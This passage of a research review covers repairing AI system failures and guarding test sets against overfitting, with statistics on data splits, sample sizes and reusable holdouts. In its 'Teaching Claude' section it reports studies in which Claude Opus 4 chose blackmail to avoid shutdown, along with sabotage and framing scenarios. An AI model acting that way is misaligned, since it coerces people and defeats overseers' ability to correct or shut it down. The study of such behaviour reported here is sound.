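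Wang and colleagues calculated their margins of error, mostly about one point, from three runs of each finished harness. These margins cover variation in the agent's answers, but not the choice of test tasks or the chance that a second round of repairs would have produced a worse harness. Claude also decided whether its own edits had met its conditions, and no researcher checked those decisions. This could have let useless edits through, but it doesn't bias the scores on the separate test tasks.

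The table compares the main gains for which the number of measured items is known.

| Case | Gain | Items | Had anyone inspected the measured items before the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reppert and colleagues, placebo classification | 27 points | 48 | Possibly |
| Reppert and colleagues, placebo description | 40 points | 20 | Possibly |
| Reppert and colleagues, adherence | 17 points | 135 | Possibly |
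| Reppert and colleagues, QASPER | 31 points | 100 | No, the repairs came from another task |
| Nushi and colleagues, all components corrected | 29 points | 1,000 | Yes, people corrected the output for these images |
| Chen and colleagues, GAIA | 18 points | 60 | No |
| Chen and colleagues, SWE-Bench Verified | 12 points | 100 | No |
| Chen and colleagues, AppWorld | 6 points | 90 | No |
| Chen and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified | 9 points | 34 | No |

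## Do repairs aimed at a cause hold up better on new cases?

Several studies fit the idea that locating the faulty step before changing anything leads to repairs that work on new cases. But hardly anyone has fairly compared this approach with skipping the diagnosis, trying many changes and keeping whichever raised the score.

### Why repairing a cause should help

A fault in one step usually spoils many answers. For example, Ought's first system read only one paragraph, which spoiled many of its answers. Repairing such a fault should help wherever it occurs, including on papers nobody has read.

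The expected gain on new cases is

$$\text{gain} = q f - b,$$

where *q* is the share of new cases that the fault spoils, *f* is the share of those that the repair puts right, and *b* is the share of all new cases that it breaks. If a system fails on 20% of new questions because it picks the wrong passage, and a repair corrects half of these while breaking 2% of all answers, accuracy rises by 8 points. For a rule that mentions one company from one test item, *q* is practically zero.

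A team can also check a diagnosis separately from the score. If the team suspects that the software hides error messages from the model, it can count hidden errors in fresh logs, even if nobody knows the right answers to those tasks. The team can also use the diagnosis to predict which items should improve. T2A records similar predictions before testing an edit.

### Why a diagnosis may be a chance pattern

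The extra detail in intermediate outputs makes it easier to fit a repair to particular test items and provides more possible explanations for the failures. Suppose a team takes 44 measurements of each run, none of them related to failure. If it tests each at the usual 5% level, about two will look related to failure by chance. The probability of at least one false lead is about 90% if the measurements are independent. The winner's curse therefore applies to choosing among explanations too, and a language model can write a convincing story about whichever measurement came out on top.

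Both arguments can be right. Repairing a common fault will help on new cases, but a team that searches through more detail will more often repair something that was never a fault. It therefore matters a lot whether the team tests its explanation on cases other than the ones that suggested it.

### How EvalRx tests an explanation

EvalRx, the open-source system from Liu and colleagues, tries to guard against chance patterns. It assigns the labelled cases to an exploration set and a confirmation set before any analysis, then works in five stages:

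1. **Probe.** It runs the model and takes measurements on every success and failure, such as whether the answer changes when the question is reworded.
2. **Explore.** It tests which measurements go with failure, and corrects for the number of tests.
3. **Diagnose.** An AI agent turns the best leads into one to three hypotheses. Each must name the mechanism, the affected cases, the expected direction of the effect, the test and the smallest effect that counts. The system then freezes them.
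4. **Verify.** A program runs the frozen tests and marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or inconclusive.
5. **Repair.** The agent tries repairs on the exploration cases, starting with the least invasive kind, and freezes the best one. EvalRx then compares the repaired and unchanged models on the confirmation cases, and adopts the repair only if it helps enough without breaking too much.

The usual correction in the second stage is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most *k* × 5%/*m*, and keeps the first *k* results. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false leads among the kept results is at most 5%. If only one of nine measurements passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0056 instead of 0.05.

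Freezing forces the agent to be specific. Before EvalRx can test the hypothesis that "the model ignores short sounds," the agent has to say which recordings depend on a short sound, which change to those recordings should alter the answer, and in what direction.

Liu and colleagues ran the system on four text tests, three image tests and two audio tests, with four models for each type. Accuracy on the confirmation cases rose in 30 of the 36 combinations. Average gains for each model family and type of input ranged from 1.4 to 10.9 points, with an overall mean of 5.8. Claude Opus 5 ran most of the diagnosis. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it instead on the text tests, 12 of 16 combinations improved, by 5.1 points on average.

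These averages may be slightly too high. If a repair fails the final comparison, EvalRx keeps the original model, so a measured loss apparently enters the average as zero while a lucky gain counts in full. If every repair had no real effect and the measured changes had a standard error of 4 points, this rule would produce an average gain of 1.6 points. That is too small to explain a gain of 5.8 points, so most of that gain is probably real.

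### Three repairs, two supported causes

Liu and colleagues describe three cases in detail. The accuracies and counts imply that each had 125 to 128 confirmation cases.

| Test | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fixed | Broken | Supported cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (questions about charts) | Gemma-4-E2B | 49.2% | 79.7% | 45 | 6 | Yes |
| Word sorting | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 12.0% | 25.6% | 22 | 5 | Yes |
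| MMAU (questions about audio) | Gemma-4-E2B | 43.0% | 60.2% | 30 | 8 | No |

The coin-flip test is valid here because the agent had not used these cases to design or choose the repairs. Even for word sorting, the weakest of the three results, a useless repair would fix at least 22 of 27 changed items less than once in 1,000 tries. The sizes of the gains are less certain, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. Liu and colleagues also list a gain of 21.9 points for the same model on ChartQA, compared with 30.5 here.

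On ChartQA, the system took 26 measurements and passed nine on for formal testing, of which one survived the correction. Its p-value was about one in a million, so it would easily have survived a correction for all 26. The frozen tests then supported two explanations, one being that the model made calculation errors. The winning repair was a sequence of calls named "transcribe then refine zoom".

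In this case, the repair only loosely matches the diagnosed cause. Making the model copy out a chart and look again seems better suited to fixing misreading than miscalculation, although having the numbers written down could help with both. Even if the diagnosis is correct, the repair may have worked for a different reason.

For word sorting, seven of the 15 measurements tested held up. The strongest showed that the model's success depended on how the question was worded. The tests also supported the explanation that the model got stuck repeating words. A prompt requiring exact copying more than doubled accuracy, but it also made five of the 15 previously correct answers wrong.

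In the MMAU case, no proposed cause passed its tests. The tests refuted the hypothesis that the model was relying on language habits instead of the audio, and were inconclusive on two others. The agent drew on those two to design a repair, called "verify then commit", which raised accuracy by 17 points. Liu and colleagues therefore report it as an empirical repair that doesn't rest on a confirmed explanation.

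The MMAU result does not fit well with the view that repairs carry over to new cases because someone has found the cause. One of the inconclusive hypotheses may have been true, but there were too few cases to prove it. Or making a model check its answer may help with many faults, in which case the agent could have found the same repair without a diagnosis.

### Choosing repairs on the diagnosed cases

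EvalRx can use a separate set of cases for testing hypotheses and choosing repairs, but Liu and colleagues didn't use one in these experiments. They used the same exploration cases to form hypotheses, test them and choose the winning repair. Freezing a hypothesis stops the agent from changing the test after seeing the result, but a chance pattern can still pass a test on the cases where the agent found it. A "supported" cause is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

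They did this because they had few examples of each type of failure. In pilot runs, testing hypotheses on held-out cases left fewer supported causes to guide repairs. Choosing repairs on an equally small set would have added a second noisy decision. They concede that their choice "may favor interventions tailored to the diagnosed examples", and say they would prefer a separate set if they had more data.

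The noise they describe can hide which repair is better. Suppose a set contains ten cases of a fault, and one repair fixes 60% of such cases while another fixes 40%. If their successes are independent, the standard error of the difference is 22 points, larger than the true difference of 20, so the worse repair would often tie or beat the better one.

The choice doesn't inflate the reported gains, because a repair that worked only on the diagnosed cases would fail on the confirmation cases. Liu and colleagues may have missed some better repairs because of it. They published gains only for the confirmation cases, so readers can't tell how much larger the gains looked on the cases the agent had studied.

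### Does it matter where the repair is aimed?

Experiments that deliberately misdirect a repair give more direct evidence. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied language models that must choose whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. They identified each model's common errors, such as calling a tool when it should have declined. For each error, they found a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question) that should correct it. They used a detector to determine when to apply the correction.

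They then compared this correction with deliberately wrong ones on a locked test set of 548 decisions. The results for the model Phi-3.5 follow.

| Correction applied | Decisions fixed minus decisions broken |
|---|---|
| Direction for the detected error | +55 |
| Random direction of the same strength | +14 |
| Opposite direction | +14 |
| Right direction, wrong layer of the model | +3 |
| Direction for a different error | −17 |

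Aim clearly mattered. In stricter tests on three other models, none of 59 random directions did as well as the chosen one.

But a random change is a weak baseline, and a team would want to know whether the diagnosis beats the best simple alternative. On the model Qwen3-8B, Li and Li also tried a baseline that used the model's output scores and left its internal activations unchanged. It achieved almost the same net gain as the internal correction. The internal correction was more precise. Of the decisions it moved away from the targeted error, 73% reached the right action, compared with 64% for the baseline.

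An accurately aimed repair can still break many decisions that were right. The correction that gained 55 decisions on Phi-3.5 also broke 52 of the 93 previously correct decisions it touched. Li and Li also found that the layer where an error is easiest to detect isn't necessarily the best place to correct it.

### Teaching an action or teaching the reason

Fine-tuning can also target either a symptom or an underlying cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dealt with an alarming test result. The test puts a model in a fictional workplace where it could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*.

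The researchers fine-tuned another model, Claude Sonnet 4, on several kinds of data. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Data size is in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Training data | Size | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
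| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it with them, so the conversations look nothing like the test. Training on them still lowered misbehaviour as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of test-like scenarios.

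The researchers also ran an automated audit that covers a broader range of bad behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, though. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training against a test in this way makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

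Claude wrote new scenarios for the training, so this isn't overfitting to particular test items. The training carried over to other scenarios of the same kind but not to a broader range of situations. The researchers used the test to compare many versions of the training data, so the winner's curse may have made the best results look better than they were, but it couldn't account for a fall from 22% to 1%.

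The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare repairing a symptom with repairing a cause, because Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Misbehaviour was 19% without that step and about 1% with it. Both versions of the advice data dealt with users' dilemmas, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the responses rather than from the change of scenario.

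Some of the other repairs did start from a diagnosis. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour or had failed to cover situations where the model acts as an agent. They favoured the second explanation, partly because the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They took this as a sign that the model was falling back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

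They therefore trained a model on new stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios, but misbehaviour in those scenarios fell significantly. Training on a larger collection of such stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that a repair aimed at a suspected cause can help in situations that weren't in the training data. It is weaker evidence that the suspected cause was the real one, since good examples might help whatever the original problem was.

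Teaching reasons doesn't always work so well. Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Repairs chosen by score alone

Repairs can also work on new cases without anyone reading the failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents received a description of the problem and the scores of the models they trained, but never saw the test questions. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about.

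The agents had to improve three to five different benchmarks at once. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero. When the researchers let agents optimize a single benchmark, the results didn't generalize. Varied tests may therefore provide some of the protection against overfitting that people expect from diagnosing a failure's cause, because a trick that suits one test is unlikely to help on the others. However, the agents also read the research literature and had to explain each method before seeing its score.

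### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares diagnosis with a direct search for repairs under the same computing budget. HarnessFix beat Meta-Harness by about 3 points, but both systems read traces. Liu and colleagues list a comparison of diagnosis and direct search, with the same agent and computing budget for both, as future work. Researchers would also need to measure the gains on both inspected and fresh items to settle the question.

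Such an experiment could work like this:

1. Take 1,600 labelled items from one source and divide them at random into 300 for inspection, 300 for selection and 1,000 for confirmation.
2. Give the same AI agent the same total budget and the same permitted kinds of repair under three conditions. In **direct search**, it sees the failed items with their correct answers and spends everything on writing and testing repairs. In **diagnosis**, it also sees the intermediate outputs and has to test a cause before repairing it. In **sham diagnosis**, it sees the same outputs but has to work from a plausible explanation taken from a different system.
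3. Freeze the final repair, then run the old and new systems on the inspection and confirmation items.
4. Repeat with new random divisions and with several different systems.

The sham condition is there because of results like the MMAU repair. If a wrong explanation leads to repairs as good as those from the correct one, the agent benefits from structured thinking or the extra information rather than from knowing the cause.

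These invented results show why both sets of items are necessary.

| Possible result | Gain on inspected items | Gain on fresh items | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 8 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Diagnosis, if it finds real causes | 9 points | 7 points | 2 points |
| Diagnosis, if it finds chance patterns | 12 points | 4 points | 8 points |

On the inspected items alone, diagnosis would look most impressive when it was finding chance patterns.

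Diagnosis uses up part of the budget, so the direct search would try more repairs, but this is fair because a real team faces the same trade-off. A larger problem is that one run of each condition would prove very little. If gains on fresh items have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the 5% level requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5²/3² ≈ 44 runs per condition. Adding more test items can't replace these runs, because each run produces a different repair. Three conditions would take about 130 runs, which is feasible for small models, since Hu and Tang analysed 151 runs with their smallest selection set alone.

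The researchers could also score every final repair on a different kind of task. In Anthropic's experiments, training on test-like scenarios improved results on the test but not on the broader audit, and fresh items from the original source would not have revealed this problem.

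## How should data be divided so that failures can be read safely?

An ordinary repair loop can use the same protection as the experiment outlined above. The team reads failures in an inspection set, chooses between repairs on a selection set, and measures the final repair once on a confirmation set. People can then study the failures as closely as they like, because a fix that works only on the inspected items will not improve results on the other two sets. However, a careless division of the data can remove this protection, and the method requires more labelled data than many teams have.

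### Eyeball and Blackbox sets

Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineering teams, recommends splitting a large development set (labelled data that guides the work before the final test) into two parts. In his example, a model gets 20% of 5,000 items wrong, and reading all 1,000 failures would take too long. He therefore puts a random 500 items, with about 100 failures, into an "Eyeball" set that people look at. The other 4,500 form a "Blackbox" set, which people use only for scores. The Eyeball set is for inspection, the Blackbox set is for selection, and a separate test set is for confirmation.

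Ng sizes the Eyeball set by the number of failures in it. About 20 failures give a rough sense of the main problems, 50 give a good sense, and 100 give a very good one. A model that is wrong 5% of the time needs 2,000 items to produce 100 failures, so the Eyeball set has to grow as the model improves. For the Blackbox set, he suggests 1,000 to 10,000 items, though he considers even 100 useful.

If accuracy rises much faster on the Eyeball set than on the Blackbox set, the team has probably overfitted the Eyeball set and should replace it with newly labelled items or items from the Blackbox set. Moving Eyeball items into the Blackbox set would be a mistake, because someone has already read them.

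Some of the gap may be chance. If a repair changes the result on 12% of items, as in the original 500-item example, the measured gain has a standard error of about 1.5 points on 500 items and 0.5 on 4,500. Chance is an unlikely explanation only if the two gains differ by more than about 3.2 points. The gap can also be too small, because keeping whichever repair does best on the Blackbox set inflates that score too, so the team needs a third set.

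Ng allows a team to track its progress on the test set every week or month, provided that nobody uses the result for any decision, including whether to go back to last week's version. That rule is hard to follow because a team that sees its test score fall will want to do something about it, so it is easier not to check the test set during development.

### Keeping related items together

A random division can put nearly identical items in both the inspection set and the confirmation set. MGSM, a maths test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. If a team puts a random fifth of the 2,500 items into its inspection set, about 87% of the remaining items will have at least one translation in that set. A repair that fits an inspected problem could then raise the confirmation score as well. The team should divide the 250 problems instead, and keep all the translations of a problem in the same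 set. Questions about one document, requests from one customer, and reports of one software bug should also be kept together.

Keeping related items together prevents leaks between sets, but it doesn't make the items independent. For the models that Miller tested, the standard error on MGSM was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 from the simple formula, which assumes independence. The 2,500 items were only as informative as about 700 independent ones.

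Grouping can also change which results look reliable. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were treated as independent, the test was too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between models ranked next to each other. Accounting for the grouping by subject raised that number to six.

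### Dividing each kind of failure

A repair aimed at one kind of failure should be tested on new cases of that kind. Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues (2021), in *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment*, used a program to group a model's failures on medical images into types. They split each type into one part for repairing the model and another for testing it, and did the same with the images the model had originally got right.

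One of their models classified images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients with 91% accuracy. The table shows how it did on the test images after several kinds of fine-tuning.

| Images used for the repair | Unseen failures fixed, range over types | Previously correct images still correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| One failure type | 92–100% | 81% | 77% |
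| One failure type and correct images | 88–99% | 91% | 86% |
| All failure types | 40–87% | 19% | 24% |
| All failure types and correct images | 25–80% | 90% | 88% |

Every repair fixed many unseen failures but lowered overall accuracy. The original model was right on most images, so getting 9% of those wrong lowers accuracy by about 8 points, nearly as much as fixing every failure would raise it. A team that tested only on new failures would have missed this drop. The trade-off was better on a second task, finding catheters in ultrasound images, where the original model's accuracy was only 59%. Fine-tuning on all the failure types, along with images the model had gotten right, raised accuracy to 78%.

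Henn and colleagues grouped the failures into types before dividing them, so the types were based partly on the test failures. A stricter procedure would divide the data first, define the types from the inspection set, and use a fixed program to sort the failures in the other sets. Developers shouldn't sort the confirmation failures themselves, because they would have to read them to do so.

Results for a single type are often very imprecise. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 test items per language. If two systems differ on a quarter of those items, the smallest gap the benchmark can reliably detect at the 1% significance level is about 34 points. *PolyRoute* therefore doesn't rank systems by language.

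A team should also keep a regression set, a fixed collection of items that earlier versions of the model answered correctly, and run it after every repair. This helps catch damage but can't measure accuracy, because the set starts with a perfect score that can only fall. Some items will fail by chance, as happened when Xu, Yan and colleagues reran an unchanged model. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one shows how many such failures to expect.

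### Guarding the confirmation set

Before opening the confirmation set, the team should freeze the repair, the answer key and the scoring rule. It should log the date of each opening, the version tested, what people saw and what they decided next. If a repair does badly and the team tests another on the same set, the second test is adaptive reuse, even if the team reports only that result. Without a log, readers can't tell that this happened.

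Software can do some of the bookkeeping. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that counts how often a team has used its test set and requests a new one when the planned number of uses runs out. Liu and colleagues use EvalRx to record which cases belong to which set. Once developers have finished testing on the confirmation set, they can read it and reuse its labeled cases as the inspection set for their next project.

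### How many items does this take?

The cost depends on how many scores have to be reliable. Rearranging the earlier Hoeffding bound for *k* models fixed in advance gives the number of items that will keep every score within ε of population accuracy, with 95% confidence:

$$n = \frac{\ln(40k)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 20 models and a margin of two points, the formula gives ln(800)/0.0008, or about 8,400 items. In a repair loop, each model may depend on earlier scores, so the formula no longer applies when all the models are tested on one set. The team could use a fresh set in each round, but each set would need about 8,400 items for all 20 scores to be reliable together.

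| Scores that must be within two points | Items needed |
|---|---|
| One final model, measured once | 4,600 |
| 20 models fixed in advance, on one shared set | 8,400 |
| 20 adaptive rounds, with a fresh set for each | 167,000 |

Renggli and colleagues use two seconds per label in their estimates. At that pace, 167,000 labels take about 93 hours. If an expert needs five minutes per item, even 8,400 labels take 700 hours.

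The three-way division needs much less data because its guarantee covers only the final score. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, since it holds for any level of accuracy. For a model that is right about 80% of the time, the usual standard-error formula gives a margin of two percentage points with about 1,500 confirmation items.

Most teams mainly want to know whether the new version beats the old one. A paired comparison can answer this with fewer items. If one version is right and the other wrong on a share *d* of items, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain *g* at the 5% level requires about

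$$n = \frac{7.85\,d}{g^2}.$$

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. A team needs about 870 items to detect a rise from 80% to 83% when 10% of results change. Testing the two versions on separate items would take about 2,600 for each version.

Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15. He warns that common sample-size calculators are easy to misuse for paired comparisons. In one example, distinguishing 65% from 60% accuracy takes 1,028 items, but a user who applies a simple correction for pairing to the output of three of five tools and formulas gets 515.

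Formal guarantees also require fewer test items when model versions are similar. Renggli and colleagues calculate how many items are needed for 32 comparisons fixed in advance, with a margin of one point and 99.99% confidence. The number falls from about 267,000 to 29,000 if the new model changes no more than 10% of the old one's answers.

### What 100 items can and cannot show

The same formula gives the smallest gain that a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting.

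| Confirmation items | 5% of results change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Not reliably detectable | 8.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

A smaller gain can be stronger evidence than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares changes to systems that answer questions about videos. Adding evidence to the model's input gained 3 points, and choosing different video frames gained 3.5 points. The 3-point gain was more informative because adding evidence changed the results on fewer questions.

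With 100 items and 5% of results changing, the exact test usually has too few changes to reach significance. Even if every change is a fix, six are needed at the 5% level, because the two-sided probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, for six fixes and about 6% for five. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to a test with 60 tasks. A repair that truly fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none would reach significance only 7.9% of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require 157 tasks. With 100 tasks, the chance of detecting it is 38%.

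A set of 100 items can confirm a gain of 10 points or so if the repair changes few other results. It can also expose a large false gain, as Hu and Tang's 64-item audit did. If a repair breaks none of 100 previously correct answers, the team can be 95% confident that it breaks fewer than about 3% of such answers in general. But 100 items are too few to tell whether a typical three-point gain is real, or to choose reliably between two good repairs.

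### A meter for overfitting

A team that waits until the end to open its confirmation set may spend months overfitting without knowing it. *Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes ease.ml/meter, a system that warns developers earlier. The developers use a validation set as their inspection set and can read everything in it. The test set stays encrypted, and only the people who label it can read it.

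1. The developers state how many versions they plan to submit and how much error they can tolerate. The system calculates how many test items the labellers must provide.
2. The developers study the failures in the validation set and submit a repaired version.
3. The system measures the gap between that version's accuracy on the validation set and on the hidden test set. It reports only which band the gap falls into, such as 0 to 5 points.
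4. If the gap is large, the developers can get a new validation set. After the planned number of versions, the labellers prepare a new test set and the developers receive the old one.

The system adds a statistical guarantee to Ng's warning sign. It reports a band instead of the exact gap to reveal less about the test set. With five bands and 20 rounds, the reports could lead to about 120 trillion different models, but the number of test items needed grows only with the logarithm of that figure. About 45,000 items are enough to keep every version's test score within two points of its population accuracy with 95% confidence, compared with 167,000 for fresh sets.

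Another version of the meter shows only the worst band so far. It allows only about 53,000 possible models, so 18,200 items are enough, but developers can't see whether their latest repair reduced the gap.

These are still large numbers for a team that reads its failures. Hubis and colleagues replayed the history of two language projects, each with eight versions. The ordinary meter would have required 80,000 labels for a one-point margin and 90% confidence, and the worst-so-far variant would have required 50,000. The system also assumes that the source of the data doesn't change and that labellers never discuss the test items with developers. It measures overfitting rather than progress, so a repair that damages the model equally on both sets would not trigger a warning.

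### Published repairs that used test data

Some researchers have repaired models using validation or test data, or have used the test set as a validation set, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025, for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering). The study cites two methods as examples, FSGMix and DeepRepair, both of which use a model's failures to create new training images. It warns that using the data this way can bias the results, but doesn't measure by how much.

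One comparison of 16 repair methods on image classifiers used four separate sets of images. On CIFAR-10, for example, it used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for designing repairs, 5,000 for choosing the best repaired version, and 5,000 for the final test.

The gains under this division were small. Methods that adjust the whole model raised accuracy by an average of 0.17% of its starting value. Methods that change particular layers lowered it by 0.50%, and those that change individual neurons lowered it by 1.01%. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset fixed more than 5% of the failures without reducing accuracy.

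FSGMix improved accuracy on all five datasets, but by no more than 0.23%. The new comparison included different datasets and models, so these small gains don't prove that its original results were inflated. To measure any inflation, researchers would have to repeat the original experiments with and without the test data.

### When there is too little data to split

A small dataset is hard to divide into three useful sets. A team with 200 labelled items and a model that is right 80% of the time would have about 67 items in each set, and only about 13 failures to read. When the development set is small, Ng would use all of it both for reading failures and for choosing between models, despite the greater risk of overfitting. Liu and colleagues made a similar choice in EvalRx but kept their confirmation cases sealed. The selection set is usually the best one to give up, and a team that writes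 only one repair doesn't need one.

**Cross-fitting** uses every item for both reading and measurement, but never for the same repair. For example, a team with 200 items divides them into five groups of 40, runs the entire repair loop on four groups, and measures the result on the fifth. It repeats this until each group has been used once for measurement. The average gain then draws on all 200 items and isn't inflated by testing repairs on the failures used to make them.

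Cross-fitting with five groups produces five different repairs, so it estimates how well the repair loop works rather than how good the final repair is. The loop must run five times, each time with no memory of the other runs. This suits automated loops better, because a person can't forget failures they have already read. If the team adjusts the loop to improve the average score and measures it again on the same groups, it is again reusing data adaptively.

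Newly collected questions give cleaner evidence, since a question that arrives after the team has frozen its repair can't have influenced it. The team only has to label the questions on which the old and new versions disagree. As Renggli and colleagues point out, when the two versions give the same answer, the correct label doesn't affect the measured gain. If the versions disagree on 10% of 1,000 new questions, the team needs only 100 labels. The smallest gain it can detect is then about 2.8 points, compared with 8.9 for a test set of 100 questions.

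Labelling only the cases where the two versions disagree is therefore probably the best option for a team with few labels and many users. It requires plentiful unlabelled cases and a way to tell whether two answers match, which is harder for long written answers than for categories. It also measures only the gain, not either version's accuracy, which would require labels for some of the cases where they agree.

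**Generated items** are easy to produce but less trustworthy. For puzzles or arithmetic, a program may be able to create as many new problems as the team wants and check the answers. For most other tasks, a language model has to write the questions, and it may give wrong answers or make the test too easy, as many agents did when they wrote their own tests in *AppSci-Bench*.

Variants of old failures also provide less information than the same number of independent items. If a team writes ten variants of each of 20 failures, and results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 items provide only about as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36 independent ones. Variants are still useful for catching fixes that work only on the original failure. If a new rule corrects the answer to a question about a novel but fails when the question is about an opera, the rule is probably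 too narrow. If it works for both, the team still doesn't know how often real users ask such questions.

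## Can a reused test set stay valid if it reveals less?

Collecting a fresh test set for every round of repair takes a lot of data, 167,000 items in the 20-round example. A team can instead keep one set hidden, reuse it, and limit what it learns from each test. The theory behind this approach, adaptive data analysis, builds on the bit counting described earlier. The less the test results reveal about the particular items in the set, the less the team can overfit to them.

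Dwork and colleagues extend the bit count to noisy answers with a quantity called max-information. If it is *k* bits, seeing the answers can make any particular test set at most 2^*k* times as likely as it was before. The chance of a misleading result then grows by at most the same factor:

$$\Pr[\text{misleading score}] \le 2^k \times \Pr[\text{misleading score on an independent set}].$$

Short answers keep *k* small. Adding noise does too, since even a number with many digits reveals little if a slightly different test set could easily have produced it.

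### Why a stable answer generalises

Differential privacy formalises this second approach. Researchers developed it for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing a single item in the data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^ε. For ε = 0.02, that is a change of at most about 2%. Anything a team later does with the answers, including designing a new model, is equally private as long as the team doesn't look at the data again. If the team asks several questions, the values of ε add up.

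Suppose a team designs a model using only private answers about a test set. If someone had swapped one of the items for a new question before the team started, the team would probably have designed almost the same model. The model therefore does about as well on the original item as it would have done if that item had never been in the set. Since this holds for every item,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured accuracy}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{population accuracy}].$$

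With ε = 0.02 and a population accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy is at most 81.6% on average.

Making a score private also makes it less accurate. The standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/(*n*ε) to a score on *n* items. At ε = 0.02, the noise averages 10 points on 500 items, which would hide almost any real gain, but only 0.1 points on 50,000.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues reduce this cost by adding noise to a score only when the team seems to be overfitting. Their procedure, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the team can study freely and a hidden holdout set. It also has a threshold, such as four points, and a budget for the number of times it will reveal a holdout score. For each model, it does the following:

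1. It measures the model's accuracy on both sets.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the two accuracies differ by more than that.
3. If they don't, it returns the training accuracy, so the team learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

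In a repair loop, the inspection set could take the place of the training set. This is how three repaired versions might fare with a threshold of four points, leaving out the noise in the threshold:

| Version | Inspection score | Hidden score | Answer | Budget left (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 82% | 84% | 3 |
| B | 86% | 83% | 86% | 3 |
| C | 93% | 83% | 83.6% | 2 |

The answer for version B is three points too high, and the team can't tell. Thresholdout can catch large errors, but with this threshold it can't confirm a typical three-point gain. A team that repairs the failures it reads may also use up its budget quickly. In the earlier example, where fixes work only on the inspected items, inflation reached six points by the second round.

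Dwork and colleagues tested the procedure on data with no real relationship between the attributes and the labels. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier.

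With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set but no better than chance on fresh data. The holdout accuracy was inflated because the same set was used to check each attribute and then to measure the classifier's accuracy.

With Thresholdout, the classifier hardly overfitted the holdout set. For most attributes, the training and holdout correlations were so close that the procedure returned the training value, so the analyst learned almost nothing about the holdout items. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

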